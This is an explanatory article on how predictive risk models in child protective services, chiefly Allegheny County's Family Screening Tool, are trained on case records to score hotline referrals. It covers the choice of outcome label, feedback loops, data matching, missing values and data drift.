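# Predictive Risk Models in Child Protective Services: Training on Case Records and Screening New Referrals

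## How reports of child maltreatment are screened, and where a risk score comes in

A predictive risk model in child protection is a statistical model that uses existing government records to estimate how likely some later event is for a child reported as abused or neglected. The event is often placement, the child's removal from home into foster care or other out-of-home care. Some American agencies show the estimate to their child abuse hotline staff, who weigh it when deciding whether to send an investigator. The best documented of these models is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), used since August 2016 in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. By April 2024, when the county's Department of Human Services reviewed the research on such models, Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties (Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas) also had similar tools.

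### From the call to the end of a case

A case starts with a referral, in which a teacher, police officer, neighbour or someone else tells the agency that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect. A call screener takes down the allegation, identifies the other children and adults in the household, and looks them all up in official records. In Allegheny County, a typical referral takes 30 to 60 minutes to process, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). The screener and a supervisor then either screen the referral in, which opens an investigation, or screen it out, which closes it without one. In Wisconsin, the agency can still offer services to a screened-out family, according to the flow chart in the Wisconsin Department of Children and Families' *An Overview of the CPS Process*.

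If the referral goes forward, an investigator looks into the allegation and decides whether maltreatment occurred. A formal finding that it did is called substantiation. Many states also have an "alternative response" track, in which a worker assesses what the family needs without making a finding about maltreatment. The agency may then close the case, open it for continuing services, or seek to place the child outside the home if it judges the child unsafe there.

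States send their counts for most of these stages to a federal data system, and the Children's Bureau publishes the results each year in its *Child Maltreatment* series. The latest edition, released on January 16, 2026, covers the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2024. The figures below come from Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a commentary from a blog that is sceptical of recent efforts to shrink the system, and from the Child Welfare League of America (CWLA) fact sheet *The Nation's Children* (2026). The foster care count comes from a separate federal collection.

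| Stage | United States, fiscal 2024 | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals received | 4,365,000 (estimate) | referrals |
| Screened in | 2,058,720 | referrals |
| Found to be victims | 532,228 | children |
| Received services after the agency's response | 880,436 | children |
| Entered foster care | 170,955 | children |

The rows switch from counting referrals to counting children partway down, and one referral can name several children, so the rows can't all be read as shares of one another. Agencies closed more than half of all referrals at the hotline. Among children who received an investigation or an alternative response, 15.8% were substantiated victims and 56.2% had an allegation that the investigator did not substantiate. About two thirds of the children who received services were not formally classified as victims, so services do not require substantiation. There was roughly one entry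 into foster care for every 25 referrals.

Other sources give different totals. CWLA gives 4,087,496 referrals, probably because some states do not report the referrals they screen out and the federal figure includes an estimate for them. Child Trends' *State-level Data for Understanding Child Welfare in the United States* (2026) lists 167,730 foster care entries, based on a different version of the federal files.

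Agencies screened in 57.6% of referrals in 2017 and 47.1% in 2024, by Child Welfare Monitor's calculation. Reported victim rates also vary widely between states. New Jersey reported 1.2 victims per 1,000 children and Maine reported 15.4, but maltreatment is unlikely to be more than ten times as common in Maine. States define neglect differently, require different levels of evidence and screen referrals differently. Counts at any stage, and the case records used to train a risk model, therefore reflect what agencies do as well as what happens to children.

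### Pennsylvania's two kinds of referral

Pennsylvania law sorts referrals into two classes, and the county has discretion over only one. A mandatory referral (the state's term is "child protective service", or CPS) alleges abuse or severe neglect. County screeners cannot close it, and an investigation must begin within 24 hours. According to the Pennsylvania Department of Human Services' *Child Protective Services 2022 Annual Report* (2023), the investigator has 30 days to reach a finding, or 60 with a documented reason. The finding is "founded" if a court has acted, "indicated" if the agency finds substantial evidence of abuse, and "unfounded" if the allegation does not meet the legal definition. Founded and indicated reports count as substantiated, and the state keeps the perpetrator's name on file. In 2025 the department counted 39,486 reports of suspected child abuse, of which 11.6%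 were substantiated.

A discretionary referral (General Protective Services, or GPS) raises a concern that falls short of the legal definition of abuse. Annie E. Casey Foundation's *General Protective Services* gives examples including homelessness, educational neglect, domestic violence, a caregiver's drug use, poor supervision and a family's inability to provide basic necessities. The county may investigate the referral, decline to, or conduct a field screen, in which a worker visits the family to judge whether a full investigation is warranted. Before the AFST, staff in Allegheny County could not close a discretionary referral on a household with a child aged six or younger without a field screen. Between April 2010 and May 2016, staff screened out 52% of discretionary referrals, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child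 Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). An investigation of a discretionary referral cannot put a parent on the state's abuse registry, but it can lead to an open case and to the removal of a child.

Pennsylvania received far more discretionary referrals (176,496) than mandatory ones (41,070) in 2024. The federal data exclude discretionary referrals, so the national table above leaves out most of Pennsylvania's referrals. In Allegheny County, about 82% of referrals were discretionary in the period after the county introduced the AFST, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024).

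The AFST informs decisions only on discretionary referrals, because the county must investigate mandatory ones, which involve the most serious allegations. Screeners use the score for allegations of truancy, drug use and neglect, where the facts are often limited. Child Trends, writing about child welfare generally, notes that definitions of maltreatment can conflate neglect with poverty.

### Two errors and what they cost

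A screener can close a referral on a child who is later harmed, or send an investigator to a family that did not need one.

The first error harms the child, who goes without protection or help and, in the extreme case, dies. Allegheny County looked for children who were killed or critically injured by maltreatment more than 50 days after a referral that named them. It found 21 with a referral between April 2010 and February 2015, and staff had screened out 10 of them. These figures are a weak guide to policy because they are very small and do not show how many other referrals looked just as worrying at the time but were not followed by such harm.

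The second error is less visible. An investigation brings an official into the home to question a family about how it treats its children, and everyone involved knows that the children could be removed. The AFST's developers accept that investigations have "some potentially deleterious effects on families", including stigma and disruption of the home. They also point out that an investigation may be the only way for a family to get better services, in which case even a needless one can do some good. Needless investigations can also harm other families, because investigators are scarce. The number of abuse investigations in Pennsylvania that ran past 60 days rose from 254 in 2021 to 661 in 2023, then fell to 72 in 2025. The Pennsylvania Department of Human Services attributed the increase largely to staff shortages.

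Nobody can count either error directly, because harm to a screened-out child may never come to light, and an investigation that finds nothing may still have been a sensible precaution. But the county could measure what happened to children after the screening decision. Among children in discretionary referrals between March 2010 and April 2014, 13% of those screened in entered placement within two years, compared with 5% of those screened out. If placement is a fair sign of danger, the children staff screened in were, on average, in more danger than those they screened out. The screened-out children were, however, more likely to be referred again, 53% compared with 45%.

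A screener who sends more reports for investigation will miss fewer children in danger but subject more families to unnecessary investigations. Sending fewer reports has the opposite effect. To reduce both errors, the agency has to distinguish more accurately between families where a child is in danger and families where none is. The argument for giving screeners a risk score is that it could help them do this.

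### Judgement, checklists and points

The oldest method is unaided judgement, which Allegheny County relied on until 2016. Its screeners had no assessment tool, but they had an unusual amount of information because the county links records from child protection, mental health, drug treatment, homelessness and other services. Staff were supposed to review whatever was relevant, but they could not read it all. Nothing ensured that two screeners gave the same fact the same weight either, so a father's recent arrest might change the decision on one referral and go unnoticed in the next.

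Most other places use some kind of form. The simplest is a checklist, which makes the worker consider the same questions each time but may leave the weighing to the worker. An actuarial tool gives each answer a fixed number of points, based on how that answer was associated with later maltreatment in earlier cases, and the total places the family in a risk band. The best known family of such forms is Structured Decision Making. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, about two thirds of states use a version of it. In its review, the county criticizes manual tools on several grounds. A form must be short enough to complete quickly, so it omits much that matters; some questions call for opinion; workers make mistakes filling it in; and hardly anyone checks whether the points suit the local population. The county also reports that a model in California identified high-risk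 children more accurately than the state's Structured Decision Making form. These are the views of an agency that chose a predictive model instead, though its criticisms of length and subjective questions seem plausible.

An actuarial form and a predictive risk model are more alike than the argument between their supporters suggests, since both use weights derived from past cases to turn facts about a family into a number. In practice, they differ in who supplies the facts. With a form, a worker answers perhaps a dozen questions. With the AFST, the screener enters the names on the referral and clicks once, and the software pulls more than 100 factors for each child from the county's databases. The screener cannot change the result by hand, which removes one source of error and manipulation but also a chance to correct the record. A form can include what the caller has just said, whereas an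 automatic score depends on what agencies recorded earlier. If the county has nothing on a family beyond age, sex and address, the AFST produces no score.

### What the county says staff were getting wrong

To justify the change, Allegheny County ran its new model on old referrals and compared the scores with screeners' decisions. Staff had screened in 48% of the lowest-risk cases, only 1% of which led to placement within two years. They had screened out one in four of the children the model scored as highest-risk. Half of the highest-risk children who were screened in entered placement within two years, and nine in ten of those screened out were referred again.

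"Risk" in this account means the model's own score. The comparison shows how often staff disagreed with the model, and a disagreement is a mistake only if the model was right. The 1% figure suggests that many investigations of low-scoring referrals were unlikely to end in a removal, but removal is not the only reason to investigate, and the screener had heard the allegation. The high-risk referrals that were closed are harder to interpret, because some may have concerned troubled families about whom the caller had nothing serious to report that day. The figures are fair evidence that screening was inconsistent, but they cannot show how many children or families it had failed.

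### The Allegheny tool and what it means to train a model

The AFST began with a request for proposals that the county issued in 2014, which drew 15 bids. The economist Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology led the winning team, which included Emily Putnam-Hornstein of the University of Southern California. Some of the team's members had worked on an earlier model for New Zealand. In mid-2015 the team and the county chose the hotline, which they considered the most promising and most ethical place to use a prediction. The tool went live in August 2016, and Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes it as the first of its kind in child welfare. Development, software and two outside evaluations cost $1,185,424. The tool produces a score from 1 to 20, which the developers meant to cover long-run risk while the screener dealt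 with the allegation at hand. The investigator who takes over a screened-in referral never sees the score.

The score comes from supervised learning, the standard way of making a computer predict something from examples whose answers are already known. The developers turned nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014 into a table with one row for each child in each referral. A referral of July 1, 2013 that named two children, for example, became two rows. About 800 columns held features, which are facts that the county's databases could have supplied on the day of the referral, such as the number of referrals in the previous 90, 180, 365 and 548 days or whether a parent had ever been in the county jail. One more column held the label, the outcome to predict, which the developers could fill in because the two years after each referral had already passed.

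Training means finding the feature weights that make the predicted chances fit the recorded outcomes, or labels, as closely as possible. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 20 in 100 children with several recent referrals later entered placement, compared with 4 in 100 children with none. Recent referrals would then get a positive weight. With hundreds of overlapping features, nobody could work out the weights by hand, so a computer adjusts them to find the best fit. When a new call comes in, the software assembles the same features as of that day and applies the stored weights. The result estimates how often children with similar records went on to have the outcome.

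The model is trained to predict the outcome recorded in the label column, without being given a definition of maltreatment. For the first version of the AFST, the developers trained one model to predict whether a screened-out child would be referred again within two years and another to predict whether a screened-in child would enter placement.

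## Choosing the outcome the model will predict

Hotline staff want to know which children will be abused or neglected if nobody intervenes. To train a model to predict this, developers would need records showing which children came to harm within two years when the agency left them alone after a referral, but no agency has such records. The agency intervenes after many referrals, so later outcomes reflect its actions as well as the danger the child was in, as the Allegheny County Department of Human Services explains in its report on the first version of the AFST. Predicting hospital readmissions is easier because researchers can study patients who received no care after discharge.

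Even if an agency never intervened, maltreatment would be hard to measure, because much abuse never comes to light. Child maltreatment also has no agreed definition, despite more than a century of academic and government interest, according to *Aligning a Household-Level Service Array Through a Jurisdiction-Wide Child Maltreatment Prevention Effort*, a plan for a modelling study. Every model in this field therefore predicts a proxy, a recorded event that stands in for maltreatment. Erin Dalton, then a deputy director at the county department, told the Associated Press (2017) that there was no perfect outcome to predict, and that the researchers had built the best model they could of re-referral and removal.

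Developers must also decide how long to wait for the outcome. Six months, one year and two years are all common, and the AFST uses two years. In the county's old referrals, 6.7% of children entered placement within one year and 9.7% within two. The longer wait gives the model more examples of placement to learn from, but a removal 20 months after a call may have little to do with what the caller reported.

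### Deaths, injuries and repeat calls

Death or critical injury from maltreatment is the outcome closest to what everyone fears. It leaves a medical record, and a caseworker's opinion of the family influences it less than it influences a removal. But it is far too rare to use as the label. Allegheny County's 21 cases with an earlier referral were too few to train a model with hundreds of features, and a label based on them would exclude almost all neglect.

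Hospital injuries are more common, but they include ordinary childhood accidents as well as abuse. The county matched its referrals to records from the children's hospital in Pittsburgh and found that about a quarter of the children had been there at least once. Among children with a referral in the two years before an injury, the hospital recorded 1,090 accidental falls, 433 physical assaults and 13 accidents due to abandonment or neglect. A model trained on all injuries would in large part be predicting accidental falls, and the 13 neglect cases are far too few to train a model on. Some of the recorded falls may also have been unrecognised assaults. The developers instead used hospital injuries as an outside check on the finished score.

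Re-referral, by contrast, gives the model plenty of examples, since about 49% of the children had another referral within two years. Most referrals also come from people outside the agency, who can call regardless of what a caseworker thinks of the family. But a referral is only an allegation. Parents fighting over custody can make several about a child who is in no danger, and a child whom no outsider sees can suffer for years without being referred.

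The families most likely to have a child removed also differ from those most likely to be reported again. The developers grouped referrals by placement score alone. In the highest-risk group, 22% of referrals led to placement within two years, compared with 9% in the next group. Yet repeat referrals were less common in the highest-risk group, at 47% compared with 55%. One likely reason is that a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that people were calling about.

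### How much a substantiated finding tells

Researchers often use substantiation as a proxy for maltreatment (Trocmé, Knoke and colleagues, 2009, *Differentiating between substantiated, suspected, and unsubstantiated maltreatment in Canada*). However, it exists only for investigated referrals, and it depends on how much the investigator could prove as well as on how badly the child was harmed.

Drake's "harm/evidence model" treats harm and evidence as two separate dimensions. The Australian study *Opportunities for prevention* uses it to explain why "unsubstantiated" covers such different children. One child may have suffered serious harm that nobody could prove. Another may have suffered moderate harm that fell below the agency's threshold, or may live in a home with warning signs that do not yet amount to maltreatment. Others were never in danger. Some places add a middle category, "suspected",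 for part of this group, but Pennsylvania does not use one in its findings on mandatory referrals.

*Caseworker Judgments and Substantiation*, a study from the research institute RTI, examined how caseworkers reached their findings on 4,515 children in a national sample. Caseworkers substantiated 29.9% of cases. Their view of the evidence predicted the finding better than their view of the harm or the risk did, and the child's age and sex still made a difference after the researchers controlled for all three. Most cases with at least moderate harm were substantiated, so a substantiated finding usually has some basis. An unsubstantiated finding is much harder to interpret, because in 9% of all cases caseworkers reported moderate to severe harm but did not substantiate.

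Children with substantiated reports and children with unsubstantiated reports mostly have similar later outcomes, which suggests that substantiation does not reliably separate maltreated children from the rest. *Defining maltreatment according to substantiation* (Hussey, Marshall and colleagues, 2005) compared the two groups among 806 children at four American sites and found no significant difference on any of ten measures of behaviour and development at age eight. *Time to Leave Substantiation Behind* (Kohl, Jonson-Reid and Drake, 2009) used a national survey of families whom agencies had investigated in 1999 and 2000, and found that the children's later risk was similar in both groups. Substantiated cases did have more substantiated reports afterwards, but that difference weakened once the researchers allowed for other features of the case. In Australia's Northern Territory, *Opportunities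 for prevention* found that, in youth offending, children with only unsubstantiated reports were more like children with substantiated reports than like children with no child protection record.

*The impact of contamination bias when replicating maltreatment effects on child behavior* (Olson, Felt and colleagues, October 2026) also examined children whose allegations the agency had not substantiated. It used a later national survey in which caregivers answered questions about maltreatment at three interviews over three years. Of these 1,563 children, 1,503 (96%) had a caregiver who reported some maltreatment. At the last interview, the substantiated and unsubstantiated groups differed by only 0.3 points on a scale of behaviour problems with a standard deviation of ten points.

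These answers don't show that investigators wrongly cleared 96% of the families, because one report of any type of maltreatment at any interview was enough to count, even if the maltreatment came after the investigation. Caregivers of substantiated children also reported maltreatment 96% of the time (1,851 of the 1,927 with an answer), so the survey was no better than the investigators at telling the groups apart. Only 60 children had neither a finding nor a caregiver's report. Their scores were about nine points better, a large difference, but the group is too small to support a firm conclusion. Olson and colleagues note that no gold-standard measure of maltreatment exists.

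Similar outcomes also do not prove that the unsubstantiated children were maltreated. Both groups may live with poverty and other hardships that affect children regardless of how their parents treat them, and services that follow a finding may have helped the substantiated children catch up. Under any of these explanations, the difficulty in choosing a label is that a child labeled 0 may be as badly off as a child labeled 1.

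Findings also vary with the child's race. When medical professionals in the United States reported physical abuse between 2014 and 2023, the odds of substantiation were 14% higher for Black children than for white children and 32% lower for Asian children, after adjusting for factors including the child's age and neighbourhood disadvantage, according to *Physical abuse of young children reported by medical professionals*. The gaps could reflect differences in injuries that the data describe poorly, or investigators treating families differently. A model trained on the findings would reproduce the gaps in either case.

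Allegheny County had a more basic reason to look elsewhere. The developers judged that substantiation has no very meaningful definition for discretionary referrals.

### Placement as the compromise

Placement was the remaining option. About one in eleven referred children is placed within two years, which is common enough to train a model on, and placement marks when officials took the most drastic step available to them. The record comes from a court order, usually issued at the agency's request.

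The label misses every maltreated child who stays at home, whether because nobody found out about the maltreatment, because the harm did not justify removal, or because the family accepted help and things improved. The last case makes the label an odd measure of successful screening. If an investigation leads to services that keep a family safely together, the child gets the same 0 as one who was never in danger. The developers acknowledged that if investigations prevent removals, placement should be less common among screened-in children than among those screened out. But they reasoned that many placements are probably inevitable, in which case a good screener sends investigators to the families where placements will occur.

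Using placement as the outcome also includes children whom a hotline worker might not consider maltreated. Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that supervisors override many of the highest scores because the children are older and the allegations do not seem to staff like abuse or neglect. The model gives these children high scores because of their long histories with child protection and other services. The county defends the scores, saying that such children do face a higher risk of serious injury, including self-harm. That may well be right, but it suggests that the label covers both teenagers in crisis and small children whose parents endanger them, and investigating the parents may not be what a teenager in crisis needs. The county has discussed finding these young people help outside the child welfare system.

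### Why the second version dropped re-referral

The first version of the AFST (V1) had separate models for re-referral after a screen-out and placement after a screen-in because its developers had asked what a good decision would look like in each direction. After a good screen-out, nobody needs to call about the child again, while a good screen-in reaches a child in serious danger. (Restricting each model this way leaves gaps in the labels, which are a separate problem.)

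The screener saw only the highest score that either model gave to any child on the referral. If the older of two children scored 12 for placement and 15 for re-referral, and the younger scored 7 and 11, the screener saw 15. That score meant people were fairly likely to call again, but a screener could easily take it to mean the older child was in danger of removal.

The second version (V2), which replaced V1 at the end of 2018, predicts placement alone. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services gives several reasons for the change. High re-referral scores could reflect custody disputes or other situations that prompt repeated calls about the same issue. Screeners who looked at the referrals with those scores often did not think they warranted an investigation. When the developers compared scores with children's medical visits for injuries, the re-referral model added nothing to what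 the placement model already showed.

Race was another reason to switch from predicting future calls to predicting placement. Black children are more overrepresented in hotline calls than at any other stage of a case, so a model that predicts future calls tends to give them higher scores. Predicting placement avoids learning directly from calls, but callers still have some influence, because few children reach court without someone first calling the hotline.

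These are good reasons, and the change probably made the score a better guide to serious danger. But it also removed re-referral, which the county had earlier described as the outcome independent of the agency because the calls come from the community. The score is now based entirely on an outcome that the agency helps to produce.

### Danger, or the agency's response to it

Critics object that training a model to predict removals is circular. Agency staff decide which families to investigate, what to write down about them and when to ask a court for a removal, so the model learns which kinds of families the agency has tended to remove children from. If workers watched some families more closely than others in similar circumstances, they will have found more reasons to remove those families' children. The model then gives such families high scores, screeners send investigators to them more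 often, and some of those investigations end in removal. When developers retrain the model on the new cases, the new removals appear to confirm the old pattern.

Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2023) make a broader version of the argument in *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes*. They analysed caseworkers' notes from an agency in a Midwestern city and concluded that the system adds to the risks families face, because caseworkers watch parents too closely and give them little say. They argue that administrative data capture the easily counted features of a family and leave out what the agency did to it. This makes it harder to treat a case that ends badly as evidence about the parents alone. However, the notes come from families who were already receiving services, so the study cannot show how far agency behaviour affects the placement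 label in Pittsburgh.

The AFST's developers accept part of this argument, and in their report on V2 they call it a valid concern that such models may predict the "system response" instead of the underlying risk to the child. The retraining loop cannot have affected V1 or V2, because no removal in their training data can have resulted from a score. Both versions were trained on referrals made by July 2014, and the developers stopped following outcomes by July 2016, the month before the tool went live. The loop could affect a version trained on later cases, and the earlier part of the argument, about whom the agency chose to watch, applies to every version.

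The county's main answer is that judges order placements. Parents, children and the county all have lawyers at the hearing, so the county considers the outcome "reasonably independent" of its child welfare staff. This argument has some merit, because a judge can refuse a removal that the agency wants and a parent's lawyer can challenge weak evidence. The label should therefore contain fewer unjustified removals than it would if caseworkers had the final say.

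But judges rule only on the cases that come before them. If two families live in the same conditions and one is screened out while the other is investigated, only the second is likely to end up in court as a result of the referral, and much of what the judge hears will come from the investigation. Judges can correct an agency that asks for too many removals, but not one that looks for danger mainly in certain kinds of families. The county's answer would also be stronger if it included how often judges turn the county down. In the V1 report, the developers themselves described placement as a sign that child protection workers were worried enough to remove the child.

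The other reply is that nobody who works on the case after the hotline sees the score. This prevents the most obvious kind of self-fulfilling prediction, in which an investigator sees a high score, such as 19, and finds serious problems because they expect to. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) goes further and concludes that the score does not affect decisions to remove a child.

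The same paper contains evidence against that conclusion. It reports results from *AFST Disparities* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024), which compared Black and white children before and after the county adopted the tool. Among referrals that the county investigated, the gap in removal rates fell from 4.3 percentage points to 1.2, and the researchers, two of whom helped to build the AFST, attribute the fall to the tool. If they are right, the score influenced removals even though no investigator saw it, most likely by changing which families were investigated. The county welcomes this effect, but it means that placements since August 2016 depend partly on the score. Developers who use those placements as labels for a new version are therefore training it partly on the effects of the old one.

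The county could also change its policy of hiding the score. In 2019 it planned to explore showing the score to the managers and supervisors who oversee investigations, and using it in place of the state's required risk assessment. It acknowledged that wider use risked "reinforcing our own system behavior". According to its 2024 account, investigators and caseworkers still do not see the score.

Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, the ethicists who reviewed the tool before its launch, offered a different defence in an analysis published by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. They compared the AFST with predictive policing, where officers stop young Black men because officers have stopped them before. They accepted that a family's history with the agency might lead the model to overstate the family's risk. But they argued that the AFST differs from predictive policing because a high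 score prompts someone to visit the family and find out how things really are, with the aim of helping.

A visit that finds nothing wrong usually ends without a placement, so the child is labeled 0, which partly corrects the data. This correction depends on the quality of the investigation, however. Investigators sometimes discover problems that would have gone unnoticed in a family they didn't visit, and the resulting removals are recorded as successful predictions.

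### "Harm" on the web page, placement in the model

On its current web page about the AFST, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The model has no label for harm, and V2 and later versions learned from placements. The department is more exact on its analytics site, where it says the tool predicts a later foster care placement. The 2024 paper refers to safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal. That is closer to what the model predicts than "harm" is, but the data record only the removal, not how serious the problems were.

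Describing the predicted outcome loosely may mislead the people who use the score. Saxena and colleagues cite earlier research on the AFST which found that the outcome the model predicts does not match what call screeners are trying to decide. A screener who takes a high score as a forecast of injury misreads it, because the developers did not train the model to predict injury.

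## Turning case records into training data

With placement as the label, the AFST's developers built a new training table for V2. As in V1, it has one row for each child in each referral, so a child reported four times gets four rows. According to the V2 methodology report from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the table has 82,211 rows for 46,507 children, or about 1.8 rows per child, from referrals between April 1, 2010 and July 31, 2014. V1's total of nearly 77,000 is also the number of rows, not calls. The developers started with 451 features, and the fitted V2 model kept 126.

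The tool scores every child on a referral, whether or not the record lists that child as the victim. County staff had told the developers that the "victim" entry was somewhat arbitrary and that they had to assess all the children anyway. (V2 does have a feature for whether the child was listed as a victim.)

The table also depends on what counts as one referral. If one neighbour calls about a fight on Monday and another calls about the same fight on Wednesday, the row for the second call counts the first as a recent referral. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, avoided this by grouping referrals less than about two weeks apart into a single "episode". More than 95% of episodes contained only one referral, so the choice probably makes little difference for most children.

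### A made-up pair of rows

Suppose the referral of July 1, 2013 names a four-year-old girl and her ten-year-old brother. The caller reports that their mother uses drugs and that the boy often misses school, and the screener lists the mother's boyfriend as the alleged perpetrator. The columns below are real V2 features with invented values.

| Column | Girl, 4 | Brother, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Child is aged 9 to 12 | 0 | 1 |
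| Referrals in past 90 days | 1 | 1 |
| Referrals in past 365 days | 2 | 3 |
| Referrals in past 548 days | 3 | 4 |
| Placement episodes in past 548 days | 0 | 1 |
| Current allegation: caregiver substance abuse | 1 | 1 |
| Current allegation: truancy | 0 | 1 |
| Medicaid paid for the birth | 1 | 0 |
| Alleged perpetrator's months in county jail, past year | 2 | 2 |
| Parent has no behavioural health history | 0 | 0 |
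| Neighbourhood poverty rate above 30% | 0 | 0 |
| **Label: placement by July 1, 2015** | **1** | **0** |

The siblings' rows match in the columns about adults and differ in the columns about the children themselves. The look-back windows overlap, so the girl's one referral in the past 90 days is also one of her two in the past year. This lets the model distinguish a recent burst of calls from an old one. The longest window is 548 days, or 18 months, probably because the county changed its case management system in 2008. The developers' data began that September, 19 months before the first rows.

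Every feature has to describe what was on record on July 1, 2013. Suppose the police arrest the boyfriend on July 9. The arrest would help to "predict" the girl's placement in the old data, but no screener could have known about it on July 1. A model trained with it would look accurate in testing and then do worse on live calls. The label works the other way round, because it counts only what happened after the call. (The V1 report prints the outcome period for this date as starting on July 1, 2012. That must be a slip, since the model would then be "predicting" placements from the year before the call.)

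### Matching people across agencies

To fill in the boyfriend's jail column, the software has to match the man on the referral to the man in the jail's records. Allegheny County does this with a master client index, which gives each person in its data warehouse a unique number. Staff search for everyone named on the referral, and each number they find links to that person's records from the other agencies. If someone has no number, or the caller gave too little detail to identify them, the county assigns a temporary one and corrects it later. V2 has a feature for whether the child's number existed before the referral, which roughly means whether the child had already appeared in the county's records.

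Record matching can go wrong in two ways. If one child has two ID numbers, the child's history is split between them, and a girl with four past referrals may appear to have only one. If two people share an ID number, another man's jail record can end up in a father's history. Neither mistake is visible in the finished table, because both produce plausible values.

In April 2022 county staff warned a group of university researchers about errors of this kind. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports that the identity number in the researchers' data contained mistakes, apparently mostly duplicates. The county sent them a corrected number and new rules for which referrals to exclude, and they repeated their earlier analysis. The number of child records from after the tool's launch fell from 51,750 to 35,697.

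One result also reversed between the two analyses. In the first, following the AFST alone would have been right for 51.0% of children, against 46.5% for workers using the tool. In the second, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%. This comparison is unreliable because cleaning the data changed its direction. The identity numbers and the exclusions changed together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the reversal. The main finding, about racial gaps, held. The correction was to research files, so it does not show that live scores had the same errors.

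### What the features record

V2 calculates many of its features separately for each role on the referral: the child it is scoring, other alleged victims, other children, parents and alleged perpetrators. One person can have two roles, as when a parent is also the alleged perpetrator.

The largest share of the 126 features describes the family's history with child protection. Some count earlier referrals and case openings over several time windows, and earlier allegations by type. Others record whether the child was already in placement when the call came in, and how many placement episodes the child had in the previous 180, 365 and 548 days.

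V1 used only what agencies had recorded before the call. The developers thought that ignoring the current allegation might have made the scores less believable to staff. V2 adds the allegation's category, such as neglect, inadequate housing, parent-child conflict or truancy, though the category contains much less information than the caller gave. V2 also records whether the referral arrived in the morning.

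Birth certificate data were also new in V2, because the county had not been adding them to its warehouse regularly when the developers built V1. They include the parents' ages and education, whether the mother was married, whether she smoked before the pregnancy, whether she had given birth four or more times before, and who paid for the delivery.

The jail and juvenile probation features cover whether a person was ever in jail or on juvenile probation, whether they were on the day of the call, and for how many months in recent years. The behavioural health features, which cover mental health and drug or alcohol treatment, include whether a person had no history of services. The poverty features group the census poverty rate for the family's ZIP code into bands. Critics object to jail, disability and poverty data in particular.

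The V1 report from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services warns that even researchers cannot interpret the list of variables and weights as an account of what puts children in danger. When two features carry much the same information, the model may keep one and drop the other, so a strong predictor can be missing from the list.

Schools are absent because only some of the county's districts shared their data. The developers did not expect further datasets to improve accuracy much.

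#### Race

The AFST does not use a child's race. The county had decided that race could be a feature if it substantively improved the predictions, so the developers built V1 with and without it. Both versions put 49% of the referrals linked to maltreatment deaths and near-deaths in the top risk group. Including race raised the share of Black children in the top group from 51% to 56% and lowered their share in the lowest group from 19% to 15%. The developers recommended leaving race out, but added that it still affects the score through correlated features such as criminal justice history.

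V1's re-referral model still included one race-related feature, a count of the people on the referral whose race was recorded as "unknown". No feature on V2's list refers to race.

### When zero means "unknown"

V2 enters a zero for a feature when the data for it are missing. Suppose the brother in the example was born in Ohio. The county has no birth record for him, so his Medicaid column holds the same 0 as it would if private insurance had paid. The jail features cover only the Allegheny County Jail, so a man who spent last year in a jail elsewhere also gets a 0.

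The usual remedy for missing values is to add a column that marks them, which lets the model learn a separate weight for "unknown". V2 has such markers for many groups of features, including the father's education, the mother's smoking and neighbourhood poverty. The markers may also be informative, since a father's education is probably missing most often when the birth certificate names no father. But a marker works only where someone knows that a record should exist, so nobody in Pittsburgh can mark an out-of-county jail record as missing if they don't know about it.

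False zeros also caused the best documented fault in the live tool. After the 2016 launch, database queries returned zeros for some counts and yes/no features that should have had other values. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the live values with values recalculated later. Most of the scores shown on screen had been right or nearly right, but some were wrong enough to change whether the county's rule for the highest-risk referrals applied. False zeros are hard to notice because they look like a clean history. Recalculating old scores from the stored records can reveal these errors, and the county keeps the full set of inputs for every run.

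The same comparison revealed a more ordinary mismatch. Adults' recorded roles change as a case develops, so the person listed as the alleged perpetrator on the day of the call may no longer be listed that way a month later. Developers who build a training table years afterwards may be working from corrected roles and identity numbers, whereas the live tool has only what staff had entered when they ran it. This makes it harder to follow the rule of using only what was known on the day. In 2018 the county brought in data entry specialists, partly because slow data entry risked leaving the AFST's inputs out of date.

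### Records that change their meaning

A model's weights stay the same until someone refits it, but agencies keep changing their forms, codes and rules. If a column's meaning changes after training, the weight the model learned for it no longer fits. This problem is usually called data drift.

Of the 71 features in V1's placement model, 16 came from public benefits records on food stamps, cash assistance and Supplemental Security Income, which supports disabled and elderly people with low incomes. V2 dropped all 16 because of drift, meaning the benefits data had changed and no longer matched the data used to build V1.

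The behavioural health data had a similar problem. V1 counted events related to particular diagnoses, such as neurotic disorders and substance use. The definitions and groupings of diagnoses then changed, and the developers had no information for translating the old groups into the new ones, so they dropped most of these fields and kept only general ones.

The team made these changes for technical reasons, not as a concession to critics. It was planning to bring behavioural health back, organised by type and severity of service. V2 also kept some information about public benefits through Medicaid payment for a birth, which is a fair sign that the family had a low income at the time.

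Changes in the agency's own rules can also cause drift, and Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince list several that could have done so. Until March 15, 2019, an investigation that reached its 60th day automatically became an open case. After that date, the automatic outcome was not to open a case. V2 gives weight to past case openings, but some older cases may have been opened mostly because the investigation missed its deadline.

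In early 2019, the intake office began receiving hundreds of truancy hearing notices. Staff at first treated them as ordinary referrals and screened in almost all of them. They then started screening them out, and by summer the notices had largely stopped going to call screeners. The county's analysts later created a marker so they could exclude the notices from their studies.

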